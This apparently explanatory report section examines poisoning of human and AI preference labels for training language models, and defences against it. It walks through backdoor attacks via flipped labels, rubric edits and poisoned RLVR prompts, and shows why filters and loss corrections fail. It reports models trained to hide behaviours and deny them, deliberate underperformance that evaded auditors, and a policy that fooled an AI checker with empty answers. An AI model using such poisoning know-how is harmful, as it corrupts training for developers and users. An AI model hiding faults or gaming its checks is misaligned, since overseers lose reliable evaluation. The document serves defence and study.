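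In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the agent used only ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best added tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Every model had a planted behaviour, so these figures give no false-alarm rate.

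The agent could find flattery and self-promotion through conversation alone, since they appear in ordinary answers. Conversation rarely exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had a tool that made the model write the user's messages as well as its own, it found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on some versions of the model, because the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

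One of the two methods used to teach the models not to confess was KTO, a form of preference training, with confessions as the downvoted examples. Models trained on example conversations and then with KTO were the hardest to audit, with audits succeeding 22.2% of the time on average. The researchers deliberately preserved the hidden behaviour during this training. Even so, the result suggests that preference training can stop a model from talking about a fault without removing it.

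People can conduct audits too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams, equipped with auditing tools, found a hidden objective in a model. In another 2025 study, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could use only the models' inputs and outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. These auditors were investigating models they had reason to suspect, which is very different from routinely choosing the better of two answers, as human raters do.

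### What this leaves for human labels

Annotators can notice a poisoned behaviour on their own if it appears on ordinary prompts and looks wrong to them. Training on their labels can then remove it, as with any other common and visible fault. Neither is possible for a backdoor whose trigger the annotators don't type.

Preference labels alone cannot trace a harmful answer to a backdoor, because they record which answer a person preferred and not why the model wrote the other one. Even if an annotator happened to see a prompt containing the trigger and rejected the harmful answer, the developer would have one more label against harmful answers and no reason to examine the odd word in the prompt that set it off.

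A backdoor is much easier to remove once a scanner or an audit has found its trigger. Huang and colleagues trained their models to respond normally to the known trigger, which stopped the backdoor completely in 37 of 40 runs and cut its success rate to 1% or 2% in the others. They used ready-made examples of good behaviour, but annotators could do something similar by comparing answers to prompts that contain the trigger. If 2,130 false labels were still in the dataset, annotators would have to add about 2,130 honest ones just to match them in number. Searching the dataset for the trigger and deleting the false labels before training again would take less work.

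## Which defences keep false labels out or limit their effect?

Deleting false labels is easier than repairing a model that has learned from them, and keeping them out is easier still. Developers can keep out or delete some false labels while they collect the data. Training can then limit the effect of those that get through, and checks before and after release may catch some of the remaining damage.

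### Separate raters and majority votes

In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the annotator who puts the trigger into a prompt also labels the answers. A developer can limit the harm by sending each prompt to another, randomly chosen annotator for rating. If 5% of annotators are malicious and work together, they can still put the trigger into 5% of all prompts, but honest annotators now rate 95% of those prompts. Even if the attackers recognise each other's trigger and reverse every label they give, the false labels do no more harm on triggered prompts than random flips at the same rate. If 80% of honest labels favour the safe answer, the reward gap on these prompts is 1.21 in its favour, compared with −1.39 when the attackers labelled their own prompts, so the reward model still ranks the answers correctly.

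Having one person write the prompts and another choose the answers takes more time. Anthropic's annotators chose an answer at every turn of their own conversations, whereas a second person would have to read the whole exchange first and might misjudge what the writer wanted. With user votes, the developer would also have to show private conversations to strangers.

Having several people rate each pair adds protection. Suppose three randomly assigned raters judge every pair, the majority decides, and 5% of raters are malicious. At least two of the three are malicious in this share of pairs:

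$$3\times 0.05^2\times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725$$

So the attackers control about 0.7% of pairs outright, compared with 5% when a single rater decides.

They influence more than that, because honest raters make mistakes. One malicious rater among three wins the vote whenever either honest rater is wrong. The next table shows the share of pairs that end up with the wrong label if malicious raters always choose the worse answer and honest raters err independently. The 16% error rate is the one calculated earlier from the agreement among InstructGPT's annotators.

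| Honest error rate | One rater, no attack | One rater, 5% malicious | Three raters, no attack | Three raters, 5% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 6.9% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 16% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

On easy pairs, the majority vote cuts the attackers' contribution from 4.9 percentage points to about 1.2. On hard pairs it barely helps, cutting their contribution from 4.2 points with one rater to 3.7 with three. Majority voting is therefore useful against attacks like Rando and Tramèr's, where any honest person can see that the label is wrong, but does little against a comfortable falsehood that honest raters may also prefer.

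Taking the majority of three votes can let colluding attackers decide more labels than they could with single raters, if they can influence who rates what. Suppose 10,000 pairs get three votes each and the attackers have 5% of the 30,000 votes, which is 1,500. If they can pick their own pairs, or one person runs several accounts, they can place two votes on each of 750 pairs and decide 7.5% of the dataset. With one rater per pair, they would decide 500 pairs, or 5%. To guard against this, the developer has to assign pairs at random and make sure that the three votes on each pair come from different people.

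Using three raters triples the cost per pair, but the loss in quality from comparing fewer pairs may be small. If the benefit of more comparisons grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number, as Aouad and colleagues' simulations suggest, using 100,000 labels on 33,000 pairs instead of 100,000 lowers the gain by about 5%. Developers could also reserve extra raters for pairs that concern safety.

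### Test items, account limits and records

Developers can catch some false labels by mixing in pairs whose right answer they already know. A rater who reverses a tenth of all labels at random has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 of these pairs without reversing one. But a rater who lies only when he sees his own trigger will label them all honestly.

To catch an annotator who submits false labels, trusted staff would have to re-rate some of his actual work. If a tenth of his labels are false, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one, but staff must still recognise it. Researchers and annotators at Anthropic agreed on only about 63% of pairs. At that rate, staff would disagree with an honest annotator on about 11 of 30 labels, give or take 3, so three more disagreements would not prove that any labels were false. A label that ranks instructions for a crime above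 a refusal is stronger evidence, and staff who look specifically for such labels need far fewer samples.

Limiting how many labels each account can contribute forces an attacker to use more accounts. With a limit of 200, the 2,130 false labels behind Rando and Tramèr's backdoor would have required 11 accounts, though the 212 that corrupted the reward model would have required only two. Because the limit restricts the number of false labels, it stays useful if an attack needs the same number however large the dataset is. On an open website, an attacker can get round it by registering more accounts. For a small paid team, where 20 people may produce most of the data, a limit is expensive because more people would be needed to label the same amount.

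If a developer records who wrote each prompt, who rated the answers, when, and which version of the model produced them, then on finding one false label they can find everything else from that account and retrain without it. Such records also make some attacks easier to see, though they do not block anything by themselves. A strange word in 200 of 42,000 prompts is easy to overlook, but it stands out if the records show that all 200 came from one person. Someone who downloads a public dataset has only the records that its publisher chose to include, and the publisher may be the attacker.

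### Why filters miss poisoned preferences

Filtering, the most common defence against other kinds of poisoning, scores each example by how odd it looks and discards the oddest. Baumgärtner and colleagues found it ineffective against their attack because the poisoned preferences were hard to tell from honest ones. Wang and colleagues considered only one simple filter, based on the training loss, and described defence as an open research problem. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that existing defences gave limited protection against label flips in earlier experiments.

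*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports how well two detectors found poisoned preference pairs for reward models that score generated images. The first flagged pairs in which the preferred image had an unusually low reward, and the second flagged pairs in which the preferred image scored unusually badly against the rejected one. With the threshold set so that 5% of clean pairs were wrongly flagged, the first detector caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs and the second caught 4.5%. Flagging 5% of pairs at random would have caught 5%. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs with 5,000 poisoned, the first detector would remove about 430 poisoned pairs and 4,750 clean ones.

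Poisoned data can even look more normal than honest data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested two filters on poisoned examples for supervised fine-tuning. The first flagged prompts that a language model found hard to predict. At a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in the other two. The second flagged examples that still had a high loss after two passes of training. But poisoned examples almost always had a lower loss than clean ones, presumably because the attacker's rule was simple and consistent while honest answers varied.

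The researchers point out that removing the examples with the lowest loss instead might therefore help. In two of the three tasks, every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one. But such a filter will also discard honest examples that are easy to learn, and an attacker who knows about it can make the poisoned examples less uniform.

Rewriting prompts before training removes some triggers without anyone having to find them. In the same study, three language models paraphrased the poisoned examples. This almost completely removed triggers made of rare or invisible characters, but a trigger based on the subject of the text remained in more than 99% of cases. A developer who tried this on preference data would have to check that each label still fitted the rewritten prompt.

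*SAFER* (2025) instead breaks the reward model's activations down into interpretable features and uses them to choose which preference pairs to clean up. The same features can also identify pairs to poison, so an attacker with access to the reward model could use the technique too.

### Correcting the loss for random errors

If a developer can't tell which labels are wrong, knowing how many are wrong may still help. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance reverses each label with the same probability $\varepsilon$, below one half. Write $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair in which the label says that $w$ beat $l$. The corrected loss is

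$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(w,l) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

One defence against randomly reversed labels subtracts from each pair's loss a little of the loss the pair would have had with the opposite label. Averaged over the random reversals, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels. The developer can apply the same correction when training a reward model.

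The correction has a simple effect on the example in which 80% of people prefer A. If chance reverses 10% of labels, the observed share for A falls to 74%. The corrected loss treats an observed share $p'$ as if it were

$$\frac{p'-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{0.74-0.10}{0.80} = 0.80$$

which restores the original preference.

In one test, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels on pairs of film reviews and trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive ones. Ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88 out of 1 after 1,000 steps, and the corrected version reached 0.99, as high as DPO on clean labels. With PPO, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. The main drawback is that the correction needs more data. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, the developer in theory needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, which is about 1.6 times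 as many when 10% are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

Now suppose an attacker reverses 5% of all labels, every one of them on prompts with his trigger. A developer who somehow knows the correct overall rate sets $\varepsilon = 0.05$. On triggered prompts the observed share for A is 20%, and the corrected loss treats it as

$$\frac{0.20-0.05}{0.90} \approx 0.167$$

The correction makes the backdoor slightly stronger, moving the reward gap on triggered prompts from −1.39 to −1.61. It assumes that errors have weakened every preference by the same amount, and it compensates by amplifying the majority preference, which on triggered prompts is the attacker's.

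In each training update, the corrected loss adds the constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the strength with which every label pulls on the policy. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that a reversed label therefore pulls harder in the wrong direction than it would under ordinary DPO. This is harmless on average if honest labels outnumber false ones on every kind of prompt, but a trigger prevents that. This explains why the method, under the name rDPO, gave almost no protection in *PoisonBench*.

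Later methods handle random errors better. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO, which changes how much weight each pair gets during training and adds a parameter that developers may have to tune for each dataset. *CompassDPO* (2026) compared several such methods on safety data with 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels reversed at random. All of them got worse as the errors increased. rDPO declined more slowly than ordinary DPO but still noticeably, Dr. DPO did better, and the paper's own method, which limits updates that conflict with the general direction of training, did best. Because the labels were reversed at random, the results don't show that the newer methods can stop an attacker who concentrates the reversals.

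### Training that assumes a deliberate attacker

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow an attacker to inspect the whole dataset and change up to a share $\varepsilon$ of it in any way, including the answers. Their method fits the reward model only to the labels that are easiest to reconcile with each other:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N}\; \sum_{n\in S} \log P_\theta(o_n \mid x_n)$$

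Here $N$ is the number of labels, $o_n$ is the label on pair $n$, $x_n$ describes the difference between the two answers, and $S$ is the set of labels that the developer keeps. Finding the best set directly is generally too hard, so the algorithm alternates between fitting the reward model and dropping the share $\varepsilon$ of labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The developer then trains a policy on a pessimistic version of the reward, based on the worst case within the remaining uncertainty.

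For linear models, Mandal and colleagues prove that if the data cover every direction in which answers can differ, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by an amount roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$. Under weaker conditions, the shortfall grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these are 0.1 and 0.32, so the guarantee is less reassuring. The developer must also supply $\varepsilon$ in advance.

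A secret trigger can violate the coverage condition. The proportional bound divides by a measure of how well the data cover the least-covered direction. If honest prompts never contain the trigger, that measure is zero for the trigger's effect, and the bound guarantees nothing. Intuitively, a reward model that has learned the backdoor assigns quite high probability to the attacker's labels, so trimming the improbable labels may instead remove those of honest people in the minority. Trimming works better against false labels on ordinary prompts, where honest labels contradict them.

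Yang, Xu and Lai, who analysed label flips in DPO, have also proposed a defence. Their method, described in Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, drops the pairs whose reversal could do the most damage, without judging whether anyone has reversed them. The score for each pair is

$$s_i = \beta\,\|\psi(x_i,y_w) - \psi(x_i,y_l)\|$$

that is, the penalty weight $\beta$ times the distance between the features of the two answers. Reversing the label leaves this distance unchanged, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't hide a pair from the defence.

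The developer sets $K$ to the most flips the attacker could have made and drops the $K$ pairs with the highest scores. If $\delta$ is the highest score that remains, the surviving flips can shift the average gradient by at most $K\delta/(N-K)$, where $N$ is the original number of pairs. Suppose $N$ is 100,000, $K$ is 1,000, the highest possible score is 2 and $\delta$ is 1.5. The limit is about 0.015, compared with 0.020 if the developer drops nothing. The method helps much more if a few pairs have far higher scores than the rest. A softer version keeps the high-scoring pairs but gives them less weight.

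Yang and colleagues tested both versions on 160,000 preference pairs from Stanford, with 30% of the labels reversed. They used the KL divergence to measure how far each policy was from one trained on clean labels. When the attacker had reversed the highest-scoring pairs, the distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the softer version and 0.018 for full trimming. That is the most favourable case, since trimming deletes the same pairs that the attacker chose.

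Against an attack aimed at a particular target policy, the improvement was much smaller. Trimming combined with a penalty on large parameter changes gave a distance of 0.118, and the penalty alone gave 0.130. When the attacker had reversed fewer labels, trimming could do more harm than the attack because it removed honest data. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer sets $K$ too low, but setting it too high discards good data. The main experiments used a simple policy built on fixed text features, not a language model that writes answers.

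Yang and colleagues also show how a developer could rule out some attacks. Their earlier lower bound gives the minimum number of flips needed to reach a given target policy. In the example where that minimum was 100, an attacker restricted to 50 flips by account limits could not reach the target exactly. But the developer has to specify which target policy to guard against and calculate the bound from clean labels, which the developer may not have.

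A simpler precaution is to train the reward model and the policy on separate data. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that this made their attack less effective. In Rando and Tramèr's set-up, taking the PPO prompts from another source would keep the policy from being trained on triggered prompts, but would require collecting more prompts.

### Giving each annotator limited influence

The losses above treat all labels alike, whoever gave them. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) instead assume that each annotator wants the final model to suit his own taste and will misreport his preferences if that helps. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting.

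Existing methods are not strategyproof, which means that an annotator can gain by misreporting preferences. In an example adapted from Kleine Buening and colleagues, one annotator cares only about brevity and another only about accuracy. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on accuracy. If both annotators are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If the first pretends to dislike accuracy as strongly as he likes brevity, his reports cancel the second annotator's reports on accuracy. B then wins by 0.75 to 0.5, although it scores 0 on the only quality the second annotator values. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single dishonest annotator can ruin the policy almost completely, however many honest ones there are.

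Their remedy estimates a separate set of reward weights for each annotator, then takes the median of each weight across annotators. Suppose four honest annotators give harmlessness weights of 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, and a fifth reports −50. The average, −8.9, would reward the model for harmful responses, but the median is 1.3. The method then chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable estimates, as Mandal and colleagues' method does.

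A median could also stop a secret trigger, although the paper does not study backdoors. In the toy reward model from earlier, $v$ is the extra weight on harmlessness when the trigger is present. Honest annotators have never seen the trigger, so if training leaves their estimates of $v$ at zero, the median is zero too, however extreme the attacker's estimate. When the developer pools all the labels, only the attacker's labels contain information about $v$, so he alone determines its value. With a median, he would need to control more than half of the annotators to do this.

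Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any perfectly strategyproof method, under which annotators never gain by lying, can in the worst case achieve only $1/k$ of the benefit of the best policy, where $k$ is the number of annotators. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. This limit does not apply to the median, because it relies on the assumption that policies can vary each quality independently and because annotators may still gain a little from lying. That possible gain shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels each annotator supplies.

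Every annotator must therefore label enough varied pairs to reveal his own preferences. A paid annotator might do this, but a chatbot user who rates two responses a month won't. The theory also covers only linear rewards, and training a separate neural reward model for each person would take a lot of computation.

As a cheaper approximation, the developer could divide the annotators into five groups, train an ensemble of five reward models, one on each group's labels, and use the median of their scores. One attacker can then corrupt only one model. Three attackers have a 48% chance of landing in three different groups, and could then control the median if each supplied enough false labels. Dividing the labels at random, instead of the annotators, would remove this protection because each model would get a fifth of the attacker's labels, at the same poisoning rate as before. Grouping the annotators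 also leaves each model with only a fifth of the data, so it judges ordinary answers less accurately.

### When poisoned data improves the benchmark

After training, developers usually check whether the new model beats the old one. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* shows why an improvement is weak evidence that the data were clean. The researchers use "BenchDoor" for attacks in which the poisoned data also raise the model's score on a benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use the data. They tested these attacks on Qwen and Gemma models with three and four billion parameters. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions, classifying the sentiment of tweets, and responding to harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

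In the scenario closest to a poisoned public dataset, the attacker supplies training data but never touches the benchmark. Benchmark scores rose by 2.3 to 37.3 percentage points, and the backdoor worked on 92% to 100% of new inputs with the trigger. The gains were real because only 2% to 10% of the examples were poisoned, and the rest taught the model the task. The gain shrank as the researchers poisoned more of the data, so a careful attacker would keep the poisoning rate low.

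In other scenarios, the attacker controls the benchmark itself, and the developer improperly trains on its questions. Removing training examples that closely resembled the benchmark did not help once a language model had paraphrased them. Scores rose and the backdoor worked at least 82% of the time in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario. The researchers ran each combination only once, so the exact figures may vary.

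Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning. The two models trained with DPO on poisoned pairs also became more helpful, by 1.0 and 18.3 points, and the backdoor had less effect on the model that improved more. A developer who judged the data by the size of the gain would have seen no sign of poisoning in either case.

A trusted test set avoids one of these problems. The developer's own staff write it, and nobody who supplies training data sees it or contributes to it. If a model passes 3,000 such tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of the same kind. This result doesn't extend to prompts with a secret trigger, because they are a different kind of prompt.

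A trigger that came in through preference data is still in that data, so the developer can also test the new model on prompts from the latest batch. If 5% of the prompts are poisoned, a sample of 2,000 would include about 100 with the trigger. If the backdoor works half the time, the model would give harmful answers to about 50 prompts that share the same odd feature. At a poisoning rate of 0.5% there would be about five, which a reviewer could still find by reading every harmful answer. This check takes little effort, but it works only if the reviewer can tell that the answers are harmful, and it won't find a trigger that entered earlier, for instance during pre-training.

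Training the model once with a new batch and once without it would show more directly what the batch changes. This can double the computation needed for a round, so developers of a large model may have to run the test on a smaller one, where the poison might have a different effect.

### Limiting the damage after release

A staged release gives the new model to a few users first. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, and a service has 500 million weekly users who each have one conversation a week. A release to 1% of them would produce about 500 bad conversations in a week, compared with 50,000 after a full release. Those 500 are enough for complaints or an automatic check to reveal a visible fault. Staging does not reveal a backdoor if the attacker waits until the full release to trigger it.

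Monitoring needs evidence other than the kind of votes used to train the model, because an attacker can keep voting for the model's answers after release. Complaints, trusted reviewers and tests with known answers are harder to influence through a thumbs-up button.

Rolling back to the previous version was enough for GPT-4o, but a rollback works less well when false labels have built up over several rounds, because the previous version may have been trained on them too. To go back further, the developer must have kept older models and must know when the false labels arrived. The developer also has to remove those labels from the dataset, or the next round of training will bring the fault back. Without a record of where each label came from, the developer may have to discard the whole batch.

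## Does replacing human raters remove the risk?

A developer can replace most judgements by annotators and users, either by having another AI model compare the answers or a program check whether an answer is correct. Meta used both methods for much of Llama 3's training. Either method helps against Rando and Tramèr's attack, as does having a second annotator rate the answers. But an attacker can still try to change the AI rater, its instructions, the prompts or the tests.

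### AI raters and written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced Anthropic's human harmlessness labels with labels from an AI model. They wrote 16 principles, one of which was to choose the answer a wise and friendly person would be more likely to give. First, a model trained only to be helpful answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against randomly drawn principles and rewrote them. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. This model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate pre-trained rater model chose between them according to one random principle. The rater's probability for each answer served as the label, so the labels reflected how close the choice was. The remaining training followed the usual RLHF procedure.

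People still had a large part in this. The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model generated the other 140,335.

Crowd-workers found the model trained with the AI rater less harmful than models trained on human labels. It was also almost never evasive, whereas Anthropic's earlier annotators had rewarded evasive replies. This doesn't show the AI rater had better judgement, because the earlier annotators had different instructions, and the researchers told the crowd-workers in the new comparison to prefer answers that explained an objection. Too much training also made the model preachy or led it to add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to its replies.

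### Changing the rater's instructions or training data

Each of the 16 principles was used to produce about 11,400 labels, more than five times the 2,130 that Rando and Tramèr falsified to plant their backdoor. An insider who rewrote one principle could therefore do more damage than most annotators. But anyone can read the 16 one-sentence principles, which makes them easier to check than 180,000 labels that nobody could read and summarise.

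Reading the instructions may not be enough, however. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who can edit only the rater's written instructions and must keep the rater's accuracy on a benchmark from falling. With edited instructions, a 14-billion-parameter rater's agreement with human labels rose from 72.8% to 73.2% on a helpfulness benchmark, but fell from 61.9% to 52.4% on a different set of helpfulness questions. For harmlessness, agreement rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark, but on other data it fell from 82.6% to 54.7%, little better than guessing.

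Human reviewers favoured the edited version of the instructions when they compared it with the original without knowing which was which. The edits also misled two other raters, and a majority vote of three raters recovered at most 3.7 percentage points. When Ding and colleagues trained small models on the resulting labels, another AI judge preferred them to models trained with the original instructions in only 24% to 43% of comparisons. In their harmlessness example, the damage was needless refusals, not help with crimes.

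This attacker needs sample data from the area he wants to damage. Honest editing of the instructions did much less harm. When the researchers tuned them only to the benchmark, the rater's accuracy fell by 1.5 points on the other helpfulness questions and rose on the harmlessness data.

An attacker could also poison the rater's training data. The rater in *Constitutional AI* was a language model trained on text, and Zhang and colleagues found that some poison in pre-training data survives later training. A rater that learned a backdoor this way could mislabel every pair whose prompt contained the trigger, and the attacker would only have to submit such prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested chatbots, not raters, so their study doesn't show that this attack would work.

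### Consistent raters can still be wrong

Human raters are not very consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the median annotator in one widely used dataset gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. AI raters repeat their own ratings more reliably. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model rated 1,000 texts twice, and the two sets of ratings agreed at 0.99, where 1 is perfect. That test concerned empathy, but AI preference raters also repeat most of their verdicts.

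A rater that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI raters and found two whose judgments were highly repeatable but strongly biased by the order of the answers. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured one position 62.5% of the time, although each answer appeared equally often in both positions. The best raters in the study were right about 96% of the time on questions with objectively correct answers. The hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment were far less accurate, though their tasks were different.

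Newer AI raters have largely lost the bias towards answers in a particular position, but style still affects them. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five recent language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6% of their verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 21% and 37% for two models from 2024. On questions with definite answers, the recent models picked the better answer 94% to 98% of the time. When one answer had extra padding or an emotional tone, their accuracy fell to between 77% and 84% on average. Some of that fall may reflect sound judgement, because the emotional rewriting may also have made the answers less clear.

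Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each option without writing text. The typical language-model rater costs 37 times as much, so developers have a strong reason to switch. But giving the better answer an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

A policy can find such weaknesses without any attacker. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run in which an AI checker compared the policy's answers with known correct ones. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only short phrases introducing a solution, which the checker marked correct. The researchers then gave several checkers answers with no content at all. On one set of questions, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted an average of 51.4% of these answers, while GPT-4o accepted 10.4% and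 Claude 4 accepted 0.7%. Retraining a checker with 20,000 examples of empty answers brought its acceptance rate close to zero. Retraining can therefore fix the fault once someone notices it, but the researchers tested only one family of tricks, on models from 2025 or earlier.

### When raters share the same mistakes

Using several AI raters helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on a common benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two raters are each wrong 8% of the time and err independently, both are wrong on 0.64% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on

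$$0.08^2 + 0.56\times 0.08\times 0.92 \approx 4.8\%$$

of pairs, over seven times as many. The researchers convert the correlation $\bar\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent raters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{3}{1+2\times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

In this test, a majority vote of the three raters was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than one rater alone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result on another task, where nine raters were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than 0.1% of items.

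Mixing strong and weak raters makes their errors more independent but doesn't always make their verdicts more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the group was equivalent to 3.8 independent raters, but its majority verdict was right only 91.5% of the time.

The same problem can arise between the rater and the model in training: if both have learned the same falsehood, the rater will reward it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are accurate or come from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. A developer that uses one of its own models as the rater is therefore likely to miss some of the trained model's mistakes. Using a rival's model may not help much, since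 leading models from different companies in Hossain and colleagues' test shared about as many errors as Google's models did with one another.

### Automatic checks and the backdoor that needs no reward model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids opinions altogether. A program compares the policy's final answer with a known correct one, or runs its code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In a common version, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's:

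$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

No one can bribe or flatter a program that checks answers, but someone has to supply the problems, the reference answers and the tests. If a reference answer were false, the program would reward only the wrong solution. The program also checks only what its rules cover, so a correct answer earns full reward even if harmful text comes with it.

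In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), Guo, Shi and colleagues used this gap to plant a jailbreak backdoor with 200 poisoned prompts, without changing the checking program. They trained five open models on 8,000 maths problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 coding tasks, so about 2% of the training prompts were poisoned. The table shows how often the models trained on maths gave harmful answers to prompts containing the trigger.

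| Model | Before training | After clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |

Science and coding gave similar results. According to the abstract, the trigger degrades safety by an average of 73%, but the full results show an average rise of about 55 percentage points, from 14% to 69%, which is still a large effect. The poisoned models solved their tasks about as well as the clean ones and, without the trigger, were about as safe.

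Guo and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned prompts fixed, and the attack worked about equally well. This is more evidence that a backdoor can require a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed share of the data. When they tried 50, 100 and 200 poisoned examples with different training methods, RLHF was the hardest to backdoor, so replacing the reward model with a program made the attack easier in their experiment. Defences designed for other attacks lowered this attack's success rate by only about 10% on average.

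The attack's triggers are long instructions, which a filter or a reader could spot more easily than a single odd word. Guo and colleagues planted only jailbreak backdoors, and they say the method is impractical for tasks such as classification. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters.

### How far one corruption spreads

The next table compares the arrangements. The row on a rater's training data describes the untested possibility raised above.

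| Source of the reward | Who can corrupt it | How much one corruption affects | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | A dishonest annotator or user | That person's labels, about 4% of the data each in Anthropic's early team | A second rater, if the label is plainly wrong |
| AI rater, through its instructions | Anyone who can edit them | About 11,400 labels for one of 16 principles, or every label if the instructions never vary | Staff who compare its verdicts with people's on the data actually in use |
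| AI rater, through its training data | Anyone whose text enters that data | Every pair involving the trigger or the favoured subject | People or unrelated raters who judge the same pairs |
| AI checker with reference answers | The policy itself, by finding answers that fool the checker | Every prompt on which the trick works | Anyone who reads the answers |
| Checking program | Anyone who supplies problems, reference answers or tests | 40 rewards for each poisoned prompt in Guo and colleagues' set-up | Someone who reads whole prompts and responses |

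The 40 rewards come from eight answers to each prompt in each of five passes over the data, so 200 prompts produced 8,000 rewards.

### Having people audit the AI's judgements

Developers can also use an AI rater for most of the labels and people for the rest. In *RLTHF* (2025), people labelled a selected 6% to 7% of the pairs and GPT-4o labelled the others. Models trained on this mixture did better than models trained only on AI labels or only on human ones. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped less. If 20 people shared the human labelling equally, each would supply at most 0.35% of all the labels, compared with 5% if people labelled everything.

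People could check the pairs on which the rater is unsure. For most of the irrelevant cues that Lukassen and colleagues tested, this would work well with decision models. The cues reversed 30% of the verdicts given with less than 60% confidence and only 3% of those given with more than 90%. But an emotional tone or an invented citation in the better answer reversed confident verdicts too, and a rater with a backdoor might also be confident in its wrong verdicts. People therefore need to check some randomly chosen pairs as well.

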